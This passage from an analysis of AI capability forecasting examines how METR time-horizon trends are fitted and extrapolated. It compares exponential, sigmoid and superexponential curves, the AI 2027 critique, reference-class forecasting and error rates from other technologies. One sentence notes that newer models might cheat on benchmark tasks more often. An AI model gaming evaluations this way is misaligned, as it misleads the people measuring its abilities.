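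An error in the doubling time compounds. A forecaster who uses 131 days when the correct figure is 165 days will overestimate the horizon by a factor of 1.5 after one year, 3.3 after three years and 7.3 after five.

Errors that affect all models equally change only the level of the horizons. Faster experts would shorten all the horizons, and METR estimated in a January note that using the ordinary average of people's times instead of the geometric mean would lengthen the recorded times by about 25%. Neither should change the doubling time much.

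The note adds that even errors that grow with task length would have little effect, because task lengths span a factor of about 10,000. Suppose the recorded times are correct for the shortest tasks but become gradually too long, reaching twice the true value for the longest. That would stretch the logarithmic scale by only 7.5%, making the measured doubling time about 7% too short.

Errors confined to the longest tasks are more serious because they matter only for recent models. METR timed people on only a few of these tasks. If it has consistently misjudged the lengths of the rest, it may also have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025, as it acknowledges in its January note. METR's correction for errors in the human times makes recent progress look slower, because it lowers Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon but hardly changes those of models before Claude Opus 4.5. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had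 a horizon of 60 minutes a year before Claude Opus 4.6. Growth from there to Claude Opus 4.6's uncorrected horizon of 12 hours implies a doubling time of 3.3 months. The doubling time is 4.1 months with the corrected value of 7.6 hours, and 5.0 months with the 5.3 hours from private tasks alone. A trend line fitted to all the models would change less than this comparison of two.

An uneven scale can also distort the slope. If tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, as Fithian found, a small improvement in ability produces a large increase in horizon within that range. The best models passed through the range in the two years between GPT-4, which had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of 60 minutes. Some of the growth in those years may have come from the scale, and forecasters shouldn't expect that part to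 continue. Cheating would also distort the slope if newer models cheat more often than older ones, whichever scoring rule METR uses.

The gap Naam found between benchmarks and real work could be an error in level or in slope. If his factor of 33 for OpenAI stayed constant, a forecast with a doubling time of 131 days would be about 22 months too early. But Naam argues that the gap is growing, which would make the slope wrong as well.

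OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) only partly supports him. It estimates that from March to October, the share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for those that take four to eight. If we fit METR's curve through these figures, using the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale, the 50% horizon rises from about 51 minutes to 2.2 hours. That is a doubling time of five months, not much longer than on METR's benchmark. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes, because the curve becomes shallower. So the gap mostly reflects an error in the horizon's length at 50% reliability, and at 80% also an error in its growth rate.

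This calculation uses only four percentages, and the 80% horizons are much shorter than the tasks those percentages cover. The horizon could also rise or fall just because OpenAI's researchers gave agents different work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

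## Fitting a curve to a short series

Most forecasts of time horizons extend a straight line. The forecaster plots the logarithm of each record-setting model's horizon against its release date and fits

log₂ h = a + b × (release date) + error

Exponential growth is a straight line on this scale. The slope b is the number of doublings per year, and 1/b is the doubling time. Least-squares regression finds the a and b that minimize the sum of the squared errors.

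### An interval that widens

This worked example uses five of METR's January 2026 values, those for GPT-4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which range from 3.5 to 320 minutes. The best-fit line through them rises by 2.42 doublings a year, a doubling time of 151 days. The standard deviation around the line is about 0.35 of a doubling, or a factor of 1.3.

Even if growth really is exponential, a forecast for a new model can go wrong because that model has scatter of its own, because the line is too high or too low, or because its slope is off. Regression combines these errors as

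standard error = s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

Here s is the scatter, n the number of models, x the forecast date, xᵢ the release dates and x̄ their average. Only the last term depends on the forecast date. It is zero at the average release date (January 2025 in this example) and dominates far from the data. Five models also give a poor estimate of s, so a 95% interval extends 3.2 standard errors either side of the line, compared with two for a long series.

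| Forecast date | Value on the line | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 7 hours | 2.8 to 18 hours |
| End of 2026 | 32 hours | 11 to 96 hours |
| End of 2028 | 920 hours | 170 to 4,800 hours |

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of 12 hours, which was inside the first interval. A horizon of three hours, well below its predecessor's, would have been inside it too. When the interval is this wide, a single release can rarely show that the fitted line is wrong.

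The slope also depends heavily on GPT-4, the only one of the five models from before 2025. Without it, the doubling time falls to 120 days, and its 95% interval runs from 66 days to almost two years. The line through all five explains 99% of the variation in the logarithms, mostly because horizons rose 90-fold. This close fit does not guarantee that the line will hold next year.

Longer series give much more precise estimates. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) fits the same kind of regression to the computation used to train 47 frontier models between 2010 and 2024. The estimated doubling time is 5.3 months, with a range of 5.1 to 5.5.

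### Which years to include

METR's January fits give a doubling time of 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes in November 2025, they lead to very different forecasts:

| Data used | Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 | Horizon at the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 22 hours | 290 hours |
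| Since 2023 | 131 days | 45 hours | 2,100 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 122 hours | 36,000 hours |

At 2,000 hours a year, the last column ranges from about seven weeks to 18 years of full-time work. The interval around each doubling time doesn't include the uncertainty from choosing a period, because it is calculated for a fixed period.

The longest period soon looked too slow. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay by a METR researcher, extends the trend from 2019 to somewhat under 20 hours at the end of 2026. On the 196-day line, horizons don't reach 12 hours until July 2026, five months after Claude Opus 4.6. But that comparison relies on METR's headline figure. For early February, the three doubling times predict 6.9, 7.9 and 9.4 hours. Twelve hours is above all of them, while the alternative fit in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026)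 that uses one slope for every model gives about eight, which matches the 131-day line. (A fully consistent comparison would refit the earlier models too.)

*Jacob Hilton's Shortform* suggests using as many years of past data as the forecast looks ahead, so the last year for a one-year forecast and the last five years for a five-year forecast. This is sensible if periods of fast progress tend to be temporary, since a short one then matters less the further ahead one looks.

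Taken literally, though, the method implies an odd slowdown. Using the 89-day doubling time for the end of 2026 and the 196-day one for November 2030 gives forecasts of 122 hours and 3,400 hours. Between those dates, horizons would double only every 297 days, which is slower than in any period METR has measured. Hilton concedes that gradually reducing the weight on older data would be better than a sharp cutoff, and he puts very wide error bars on the result.

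### Four shapes that fit equally well

All these lines are based on the assumption that growth is exponential. In February 2026, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* tested that assumption by fitting four types of curve to the January data.

METR first estimates each model's horizon, then draws a line through the estimates. The reanalysis does both at once. Each AI model has an ability, and each task has a difficulty that depends on the logarithm of its human time plus a random amount that varies by task, because two tasks of the same length may not be equally hard. Ability follows one of four curves over time. A linear curve means exponential growth in horizons, a quadratic one lets growth accelerate, a power law lets it speed up or slow down, and a saturating curve levels off at a ceiling.

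The four curves fit about equally well. Their scores for predicting left-out results differ by at most about six points, and their calibration is nearly identical. Their forecasts differ much more:

| Shape | Mean date for a one-month horizon (95% credible interval) | Mean date for a 125-year horizon (95% credible interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
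| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

The linear and quadratic fits give dates ten months apart for a one-month horizon and two and a half years apart for a 125-year horizon, where their intervals overlap by only nine months. A forecaster who reported only the linear interval would leave out most of her uncertainty, even before considering a possible ceiling.

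The linear version gives a doubling time of 4.3 months (3.7 to 5.1), which matches METR's 131 days for the recent past. The reanalysis treats the human times as exact, so all its intervals are somewhat too narrow, as the post acknowledges.

Another model includes a singularity, a finite date at which the horizon becomes infinite. The posterior for that date barely moved from the prior. If the singularity is far enough away, the curve hardly bends before 2026, so dates of 2035 and 2060 would predict nearly the same horizons for every AI model tested so far. Their likelihoods are then nearly equal, and a singularity date taken from such a fit mostly reflects the forecaster's own assumption.

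A METR researcher replied in the comments that the data go back to 2019 and that a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would probably fit the whole period best. When the post's author refitted the curves to all the models, the scores came even closer together, differing by at most about three points, though every smooth curve fit poorly around a visible kink near 2024.

The forecast also depends on the reliability required. For an 80% chance of success on a randomly chosen task, the mean date for reaching a 125-year horizon moves to August 2034 on the linear curve and December 2030 on the quadratic one. METR staff disputed the horizons behind these dates. On this definition, Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon is about five minutes in the reanalysis, compared with METR's 42. A statistician who works with METR suggested that the reanalysis treated errors in estimated human times as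 real differences in difficulty.

All four curves also assume that the relation between human time and difficulty continues for tasks longer than those in METR's suite. At 2,000 hours a year, a 125-year task is more than 8,000 times as long as the longest of these. Nguyen and Fithian warn that nothing guarantees this assumption, since parts of the scale beyond 30 hours could be unusually flat or steep. Their analysis does support the straight line within the data. Estimates of ability that don't rely on an even time scale, once rescaled, track METR's original horizons almost exactly.

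### A sigmoid with its midpoint in the past

METR had considered an S-curve, or sigmoid, and reported that its inflection point, where growth stops getting steeper, would be far in the future. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a sigmoid to 15 record-setting models from METR's original data and put the inflection at 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper. This is the Wharton School curve that Alexander criticised.

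The date depends on how Ge and colleagues measured error. They minimised squared errors in minutes, while METR minimises them in the logarithm of the horizon. Suppose a curve is too high by a factor of two everywhere. It misses by four minutes for a model with a four-minute horizon, a squared error of 16, and by 160 minutes for a model with a 160-minute horizon, a squared error of 25,600, which is 1,600 times as large. In logarithms, both misses are one doubling and count equally.

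The early models therefore have almost no effect on a curve fitted in minutes, which follows the last few models. Their values rose roughly in a straight line from September 2024 to November 2025. A sigmoid is nearly straight around its inflection point, so the best fit puts that point among these later models.

The sigmoid fits very closely, with a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. But METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons, so comparing the errors in minutes is unfair, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. Fitting the logarithms also suits the data better, because METR's measurement errors are roughly proportional to the horizon. In minutes, the latest values are therefore the least certain, and the sigmoid follows them most closely.

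Their second model gives a reason why growth might look exponential and then stop. It multiplies two technologies:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

"Base" is the underlying language model's ability, and "reasoning" is the ability it gains from training to work through problems step by step. Each follows its own sigmoid, and the reasoning term is zero for models without that training. The fitted inflection points are November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until July 2026 and then flattens.

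Ge and colleagues also prove a general result about any number of technologies whose effects multiply together and which level off one after another at even intervals. In their simplified version, the product's growth rate at any moment is roughly the number of technologies that have yet to level off, so growth slows each time one does. Growth stays steady only if new technologies keep arriving as fast as the old ones level off. A forecaster who extends METR's line assumes that they will. Ge and colleagues say that only knowledge of the field can settle whether another advance as large as reasoning is coming.

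The paper says that it does not offer a rigorous forecast of its own and that continued exponential growth is plausible. It tests every curve on the same data used to fit it, its models have more parameters than METR's, and nobody has validated its assumption that the technologies multiply. The abstract makes a stronger claim, that the data do not support exponential growth, but the paper's evidence shows only that a plateau was also consistent with the data.

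The single sigmoid could soon be checked against later models. Such a curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection. The best horizons on METR's original tasks in June 2025 were between o3's 94 minutes and GPT-5's 138, so an inflection then implies a ceiling of about three to four and a half hours. Costa's conversion puts the ceiling at about five to eight hours on the newer tasks. Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours is above that range, but the lower estimates of its horizon, from 5.3 to eight hours, are not clearly above it.

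The curve failed much more clearly two months later, with Claude Mythos Preview. METR put the model's horizon at 16 hours or more, at least twice the highest of these ceilings. *Over eight months of progress in two* estimates 87 hours. It converts the model's gain on a benchmark index into 2.86 doublings from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours. Starting from eight hours would give 58. Both estimates assume that horizons kept pace with the index.

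These results rule out a ceiling of a few hours but not a higher one. Both models came out before the two-technology forecast was due to flatten.

### Why a distant ceiling leaves no trace

A sigmoid of the usual logistic form, with ceiling K, growth rate r and inflection at time t₀, is

h = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Long before t₀, the 1 in the denominator is negligible, and h is approximately K × e^(r(t − t₀)), an ordinary exponential. Doubling K and moving t₀ one doubling time later leaves this expression unchanged. Early data can therefore show how fast the curve is rising but not where it will level off.

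The gap between the two curves has a simple size. A sigmoid that has reached 10% of its ceiling is 10% below the exponential it started on, and one that has reached half its ceiling is 50% below. With a doubling time of 131 days, the warning comes late:

| Share of the ceiling reached | Shortfall from the exponential | Time left until the inflection |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 29 months |
| 10% | 10% | 14 months |
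| 25% | 25% | 7 months |
| 50% | 50% | none |

METR's time-horizon estimates for recent models could easily be off by a factor of two, which makes them too noisy to reveal a 10% shortfall from exponential growth. Horizons could be heading for a ceiling ten times their present level, with the inflection little more than a year away, and the data would still look like a straight line on a log plot.

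A forecaster who fits a sigmoid this early has to choose the ceiling herself. For *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress published in April 2025, the AI Futures Project built a statistical model of when AI would become a superhuman coder. As part of this, it fitted a logistic curve to scores on METR's RE-Bench tasks. It assumed a ceiling of 2.0, a third above its estimate of 1.5 for the best human, and reported that ceilings from 1.75 to 2.25 gave similar dates. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) points out that all of these ceilings are above 1.5, the score the curve had to reach. With a ceiling of 1.4, the curve would never have reached it. When titotal, a computational physicist, estimated the ceiling from the data, the fit implied that scores had almost stopped rising already, which he didn't believe either.

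### Each doubling 10% faster

titotal's main target was a curve that bends the other way. In the simpler version of the *AI 2027* model, the 80% time horizon starts at 15 minutes in early 2025 and first doubles in 4.5 months. The authors gave roughly equal weight, 40 to 45% each, to an exponential and a "superexponential" in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. (Even the exponential accelerated in practice, because the model separately assumed that AI would speed up research.)

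If the first doubling takes T₀ months and each later one is shorter by a fraction α, then n doublings take

T₀ × (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ) / α

As n increases, this approaches T₀/α, which is 45 months here. The first ten doublings take 29 months and the next ten take about 10 months. All the remaining doublings occur in the last five and a half months, so the horizon becomes infinite around the end of 2028.

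The date when the curve reaches infinity depends only on T₀ and α. The forecast gave T₀ an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months but fixed α at 10% without estimating it from the data. An α of 5% would have put that date 90 months away, and 15% would have put it 30 months away. titotal also objects that the starting horizon doesn't affect the date. When a Reddit user lowered the horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the model still gave mid-2026 as the most likely time for a superhuman coder.

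He then fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points. One was the *AI 2027* curve, with α estimated from the data at about 8%. The other was a curve of his own that never reaches infinity. Each has three parameters, and they fit almost equally well. By 2030, the first predicts an infinite horizon, while the second predicts a horizon of a few months.

*AI 2027* responded later that year, agreeing that many curves fit the data and that its case for the superexponential had been underdeveloped. The team paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes, and correcting a bug he had identified pushed their median date for a superhuman coder back by nine months. After further corrections from another critic and some changes by the team, Eli Lifland's median in the simpler model moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and his probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about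 55% to 30%. The team still defended the superexponential curve and said they should have given it a probability above 45%.

They also defended the curve against the nanosecond test. They argued that the doubling time depends on how capable AI already is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should lengthen the first doubling to match. Fifteen nanoseconds is about 36 doublings below 15 minutes. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the first doubling from 15 nanoseconds would take nearly 17 years. This answers the objection about the starting point, but the date at which the curve reaches infinity still depends on α, which nobody has measured. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) criticizes the team's later model on the same grounds, because the model is highly sensitive to how superexponential growth will be, and there is little data on that.

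Evidence that growth is accelerating wouldn't show that a measure will reach infinity on a definite date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives the example of a measure that grows 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. This is faster than exponential growth, but if the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, the measure is still finite on every future date. A measure reaches infinity on a definite date only if the time needed for each further step shrinks fast enough that the total time is finite. The *AI 2027* curve has this shrinkage built in.

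### How much weight an accelerating curve deserves

Hilton argued in 2025 that a forecast should give no more than about 5% weight to a superexponential fitted to horizon data. He objected to measuring how much the trend had steepened and assuming it would keep steepening. He still thought growth was fairly likely to accelerate eventually, once AI sped up AI research, and he expected a good forecast to have wide error bars on the exponential's slope.

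His main reason was that the rapid scaling-up of reinforcement learning explained the recent steepening, and this scaling-up has to slow once reinforcement learning costs as much as the rest of training. A new technique might produce another spurt, but the size of this one doesn't show how often spurts happen. He also gave a theoretical reason to expect an exponential. A task twice as long gives a model half as much feedback for the same computation, so doubling the horizon should take about twice the computation, and computation has grown exponentially.

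Lifland mostly agreed about the data. He said *AI 2027* relied mainly on conceptual arguments, and that the measurements available then hardly distinguished the two hypotheses. His own confidence came largely from the idea that long projects share a set of general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes. He thinks someone who can make steady progress on a coding project for a million years needs few new skills to continue for ten million, whereas going from one hour to ten often takes new skills. Hilton isn't convinced. He thinks combining ten intricate million-year projects into one could be a hard problem in itself.

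Another argument for faster-than-exponential growth is that a superintelligent AI, being better than people at everything, should be able to do tasks of any length. Its time horizon would then be infinite, which exponential growth never reaches. *Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential?* objects that this partly assumes its conclusion. If superintelligence requires faster-than-exponential growth, that could equally be a reason to think the present trajectory won't produce it.

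Hilton doubts that the horizon would be infinite, because no complex system is perfectly reliable. Suppose an AI succeeds at 99% of million-year tasks, and a longer task is a series of these with independent chances of failure. Its success rate falls to 90% on ten-million-year tasks and to 50% at about 69 million years, so its 50% horizon is finite. Lifland called this the main argument moving him away from a singularity, though his team later settled on infinite horizons as its best guess.

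Hilton's argument from the data is stronger, and Lifland largely conceded this. The conceptual arguments are harder to judge. They make some eventual acceleration plausible, but they don't determine when it starts or give a value for α. One of Hilton's premises was that AI helped with research far too little to affect the trend, but METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic suggests that this may no longer be true.

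Hilton has since raised a possible counterexample to his own argument. Noam Brown of OpenAI observed that the mathematics problems AI could solve had been getting about ten times longer each year, from grade-school questions that take a mathematician five seconds to Olympiad problems that take 100 minutes. He extended the trend and expected AI to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions, in perhaps 2028. By his account, AI solved one much sooner. Hilton says that a careful study showing faster-than-exponential growth in mathematics horizons would be substantial evidence against his argument.

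Such a study would have to account for selection, because companies announce the problems their models solve and not the ones they fail. A single famous success also doesn't show that a model solves half the problems of that length. Epoch's index of mathematical ability hasn't clearly accelerated over the same period, although Hilton notes that the index could keep rising linearly even if horizons measured in human time were accelerating.

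## Base rates and error sizes from other technologies

AI's record is too short to show how far forecasts based on its trends usually miss. Other technologies have decades of yearly data, so researchers can extend a trend as it looked in some past year and measure the error. A forecaster who applies their results to AI has to assume that AI resembles those technologies.

### The outside view

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed that a forecaster should start from how similar cases turned out, before considering the details of her own. Kahneman often illustrated this with a team he had joined to write a school curriculum. Its members expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. When someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how comparable teams had done, he recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team finished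 eight years later.

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, developed the idea into a procedure called reference class forecasting. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) describes three steps. The forecaster chooses a class of similar past cases, finds the distribution of their outcomes, and places the new case in that distribution. In practice, the last step means moving her best guess towards the class average and widening her interval towards the class's range. The American Planning Association endorsed the method in 2005, according to *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013).

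How far to move the guess is a matter of judgement. *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables* (2024) compares analysts' forecasts for two companies with the growth of similar firms. The forecasts for the manufacturer 3M roughly matched the record of similar firms, but the 43 analysts' forecasts for Amazon were optimistic compared with the record of 1,073 similar firms. The paper recommends that analysts reconsider when they see such a gap. Amazon was known for fast growth, so its analysts may have had good reasons for optimism, but they should state those reasons when their forecasts differ this much from the average for similar firms.

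### Which class AI belongs to

Any case belongs to many classes, and its probability depends on which of them the forecaster uses. This is the reference class problem. A 50-year-old smoker who runs marathons belongs to three groups with different death rates: 50-year-olds, smokers and runners. In 2007 the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that other interpretations of probability have versions of this problem too, although people often think it affects only those who define probability as a frequency. Someone who thinks of probabilities as degrees of belief, for example, still has to decide which frequencies should guide those beliefs.

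AI fits into at least four reference classes. Davidson puts the probability of AGI in the first year at about 1 in 300 if it is classed as an ambitious research goal, and at most 1 in 130 if it is classed as a technology that transforms work and society. If we class AI with earlier software, the best-measured example is chess programs, whose ratings rose from 1984 to 2018 without ever jumping ten years' worth of progress at once. If we class it with measured performance trends in general, 53 of the 66 technologies in one large collection clearly became cheaper.

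These base rates measure different things. Davidson's reference classes give the chance that an event happens, while the other two describe how a quantity changes over time, so two forecasters who both take the outside view can still disagree as much as they did before taking it.

Forecasters may also choose their reference classes badly. *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Sales Growth* (2021) criticises earlier studies for picking similar cases subjectively, which favours cases that come easily to mind. For AI, these are likely to be famous inventions, which are not a representative sample of technologies.

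### A random walk with drift

A forecaster who puts AI among measured trends can at least ask how large an error to expect. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived a formula for it. They treat the logarithm of a technology's unit cost, y, as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a fixed amount μ plus a random shock:

y(next year) = y(this year) + μ + shock

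For a technology that is getting cheaper, μ is negative. The shocks are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation σ.

In a random walk, a shock is permanent. If a cost ends up 10% higher than expected this year, the forecast for every later year rises by 10% too. With the straight-line fit in the previous section, an unusually bad year has no effect on later ones.

The forecaster doesn't know μ. She estimates it as the average change over the last m years and extends it τ years into the future. Her forecast then goes wrong for two reasons:

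- The cost will receive τ new shocks. Each has variance σ², so together they contribute τσ².
- Her estimate of μ includes the average of m past shocks, which has variance σ²/m. She multiplies the estimate by τ, so its error contributes τ²σ²/m.

Past and future shocks are independent, so the variances add:

error variance = σ²(τ + τ²/m)

In short forecasts, new shocks add more error than uncertainty about the drift. The two add equal amounts when the forecast extends as many years ahead as the data extend back, and in longer forecasts the drift adds more. With five observed changes, the standard error is 1.1σ one year ahead and 10σ twenty years ahead. With 33 observed changes, the standard error twenty years ahead is 5.7σ.

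The forecaster usually has to estimate σ from the same few years of data. This makes large errors more likely than under a normal distribution, so Farmer and Lafond use Student's t-distribution.

### Fifty-three technologies

To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond collected cost data on 66 technologies and kept the 53 that had clearly improved. From every past year they could, they forecast costs up to 20 years ahead, using only the six years of data up to that point. This produced 6,391 forecasts.

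The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond attribute the difference to shocks that tend to go in the same direction in successive years, so they let a fraction θ of each shock carry over into the next year. With θ at 0.63, the predicted errors matched the actual ones well at almost every horizon. For long forecasts from long records, this carryover multiplies the variance of the predicted errors by about 1.9.

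That match is weaker evidence than it seems, because they chose 0.63 to fit the errors. Estimating θ directly from the cost series gave about 0.25, which is too low to explain the large errors they found. The match is still some evidence, because a single value could easily have failed to fit all twenty horizons at once.

How the technologies were selected is a bigger concern. Farmer and Lafond kept only those that improved over their whole record, which a forecaster at the time couldn't have known. One of the 13 they dropped was nuclear electricity. Its cost in the United States generally rose by a factor of two or three, while the price of solar modules fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013. In the late 1950s, both technologies were new, and a forecaster had no record to tell them apart. Even among the technologies that improved, progress tended to be slower than forecast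 at horizons beyond 11 years, although few records are long enough to test this.

The earlier *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six formulas on 62 technologies. The best was Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. A plain exponential decline over time did almost as well. A formula that combined time and production fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final comparison. Adding a parameter to a curve of AI progress could likewise improve the fit but make the forecasts worse.

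Nagy and colleagues also found that errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. If AI is similar, finding out how erratic its progress is helps a forecaster more than choosing the best formula.

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, extended the error formula to Wright's law and tested it on 51 technologies. Even with the true future production figures, Wright's law predicted only slightly better than a time trend, because production had usually grown exponentially and so added little information beyond the date. The same problem applies to AI, where the computation used for training has also grown exponentially. While that continues, we can't tell from the data whether time horizons depend on the date or on computation. Forecasts based on the two will diverge only if the growth rate of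 computation changes.

### The formula applied to time horizons

Applying the formula to METR's series requires an estimate of σ. This worked example uses six models released at least nine months apart. *AI Doubling Rate* lists METR's original horizons for the earliest three: 2.4 seconds for GPT-2, 8.9 seconds for GPT-3 and 36 seconds for GPT-3.5. For GPT-4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, the example uses the January 2026 values.

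The time horizon doubled 13 times in 6.8 years, or 1.91 times a year. After allowing for the unequal gaps between releases, σ comes out at 0.88 doublings. In a typical year, then, the horizon ends up a factor of about 1.8 above or below where the drift alone would have taken it. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the formula gives:

| Forecast date | Central forecast | 80% interval, independent shocks | 80% interval, θ = 0.63 |
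|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 23 hours | 8 to 66 hours | 8 to 69 hours |
| End of 2028 | 330 hours | 44 to 2,400 hours | 27 to 4,000 hours |
| End of 2030 | 4,600 hours | 280 to 76,000 hours | 120 to 170,000 hours |

At 2,000 hours a year, the last interval runs from about three weeks to 85 years of full-time work.

These ranges are much wider than those from an ordinary regression. For the end of 2028, the regression in the previous section gave a 95% interval of 170 to 4,800 hours, while the random walk with independent shocks gives 9 to 12,000 hours. The examples use slightly different models, but much of the difference comes from treating shocks as permanent.

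Five changes are very few for estimating σ, so a forecaster might estimate it from other technologies instead. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also improve more erratically, and fitted two curves to this relationship. At the rate AI has been improving, one curve gives a σ of 0.90 doublings, almost the same as the estimate from METR's data. The other gives 1.5, which would widen the 80% interval for the end of 2028 to between 20 and 5,400 hours if shocks are independent.

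Both curves have to be extrapolated beyond their data. Time horizons grew by a factor of 3.8 a year, while DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in the collection, became about 2.3 times cheaper each year.

### From dollars to minutes

Permanent shocks are a plausible assumption for AI. When a company finds a better way to train models, its later models normally keep the benefit, and competitors who copy the method benefit too. If progress stalls for a year, the next year may not make up the lost ground. A straight-line regression assumes that it will, which is a good reason to distrust its narrow intervals.

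Other parts of the model fit less well. It allows for reversals because costs can rise, so it gives some probability to a fall in the longest horizon reached so far, which can't happen. With θ at 0.63, the 95% interval for the end of 2028 begins at 3.6 hours, although Claude Opus 4.5 had already reached 5.3 hours.

It also treats measurement errors as real changes, although much of the error in METR's estimate for one model won't carry over to the next. This matters most for models released close together. If we add o3 and GPT-5 to the six models, σ rises from 0.88 to 1.0. Two thirds of the variation then comes from o3, which came out only two months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had twice its horizon.

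Measurement errors also affect the choice of θ. If METR overestimates one model, the step up to it looks too big and the next step looks too small, so successive changes tend to fall on opposite sides of the average. Farmer and Lafond found the reverse. They also note that many of their figures are yearly averages, and averaging can make successive changes look alike even when the underlying shocks are independent. METR's figures aren't yearly averages. For both reasons, the narrower intervals in the table seem more suitable for AI than those with θ = 0.63.

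Progress is also hard to measure in consistent units. A kilowatt-hour of electricity is the same in any decade, but Farmer and Lafond admit that few technologies have such a convenient unit. Their data include televisions, for example, which improved greatly in quality. An hour of human work is also a fixed unit, but Fithian found that the time-horizon scale is uneven, which distorts both the drift and the size of the shocks.

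Finally, 39 of the 53 technologies that AI is being compared with are chemicals or metals, and most of the 53 became cheaper by less than 10% a year. Lafond and colleagues say they built their closely related database from published experience curves, not from a representative sample of technologies.

### Sudden jumps

Farmer and Lafond found little evidence that extreme shocks are more common than a normal distribution implies. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, searched specifically for sudden jumps.

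AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years earlier the new value arrived than the past trend predicted. If a measure has been rising by two units a year and then rises by 200 over five years, it makes 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years. AI Impacts counted jumps of at least ten years and called those of at least 100 years large.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) investigated 38 trends and found 88 jumps in 20 of them, including 39 large ones. Many of these were in sparse or irregular data, where it was hard to say what the trend had been. Only ten events produced a large jump that clearly broke with an established trend, and those jumps occurred in 12 of the 38 trends. The ten events include the first Egyptian pyramid, two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight and a new kind of superconductor. The nuclear bomb had the most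 extreme consequences. Over about a thousand years, the power of explosives per unit of weight had risen from roughly half to twice that of TNT. In 1945 it reached 4,500 times that of TNT.

The researchers chose trends they thought were likely to contain jumps, so 12 out of 38 is a rough upper limit for technologies in general. Clear, large jumps happened about once per thousand years of trend, but they accounted for 14% of the progress.

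Some jumps came from gradual improvement that the measure didn't capture. Aeroplanes had become steadily faster since 1903, but they didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. One did so in 1919, and the record speed rose about fourfold. A measure of AI could jump in the same way if it counts a task only when a model can do every part of it.

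Whether something counts as a jump also depends on the curve used for the earlier trend. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in the size of warships. But warships had been growing faster than exponentially, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic trend. That hyperbola would have reached infinity in the late 1860s, but Grace reports that it apparently took about forty years for anyone to build a larger ship. This is a useful precedent for forecasts in which AI time horizons become infinite on a particular date.

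Measuring jumps in years of progress makes the survey hard to apply to AI. At METR's doubling time of 196 days, ten years of progress multiplies the time horizon by about 400,000. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon would have to jump from 320 minutes to about a thousand years of full-time work to count as even a moderate jump. The gain that *Over eight months of progress in two* attributes to Claude Mythos Preview would be a jump of about six months. The lack of jumps in chess ratings and image recognition, the two AI trends in the survey, is therefore not very reassuring, because a jump in AI could upset every plan based on its trend and still be too small to meet AI Impacts' definition.

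Choosing a reference class is a problem even within this one survey. Grace found an average of 4.6 jumps per trend for features of products, such as the size of ships, and 0.7 for everything else. Time horizons could reasonably go in either group. They describe something people buy, but they are also meant to measure overall performance, and measures of performance were less prone to jumps than individual features.

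### Expecting a trend to level off

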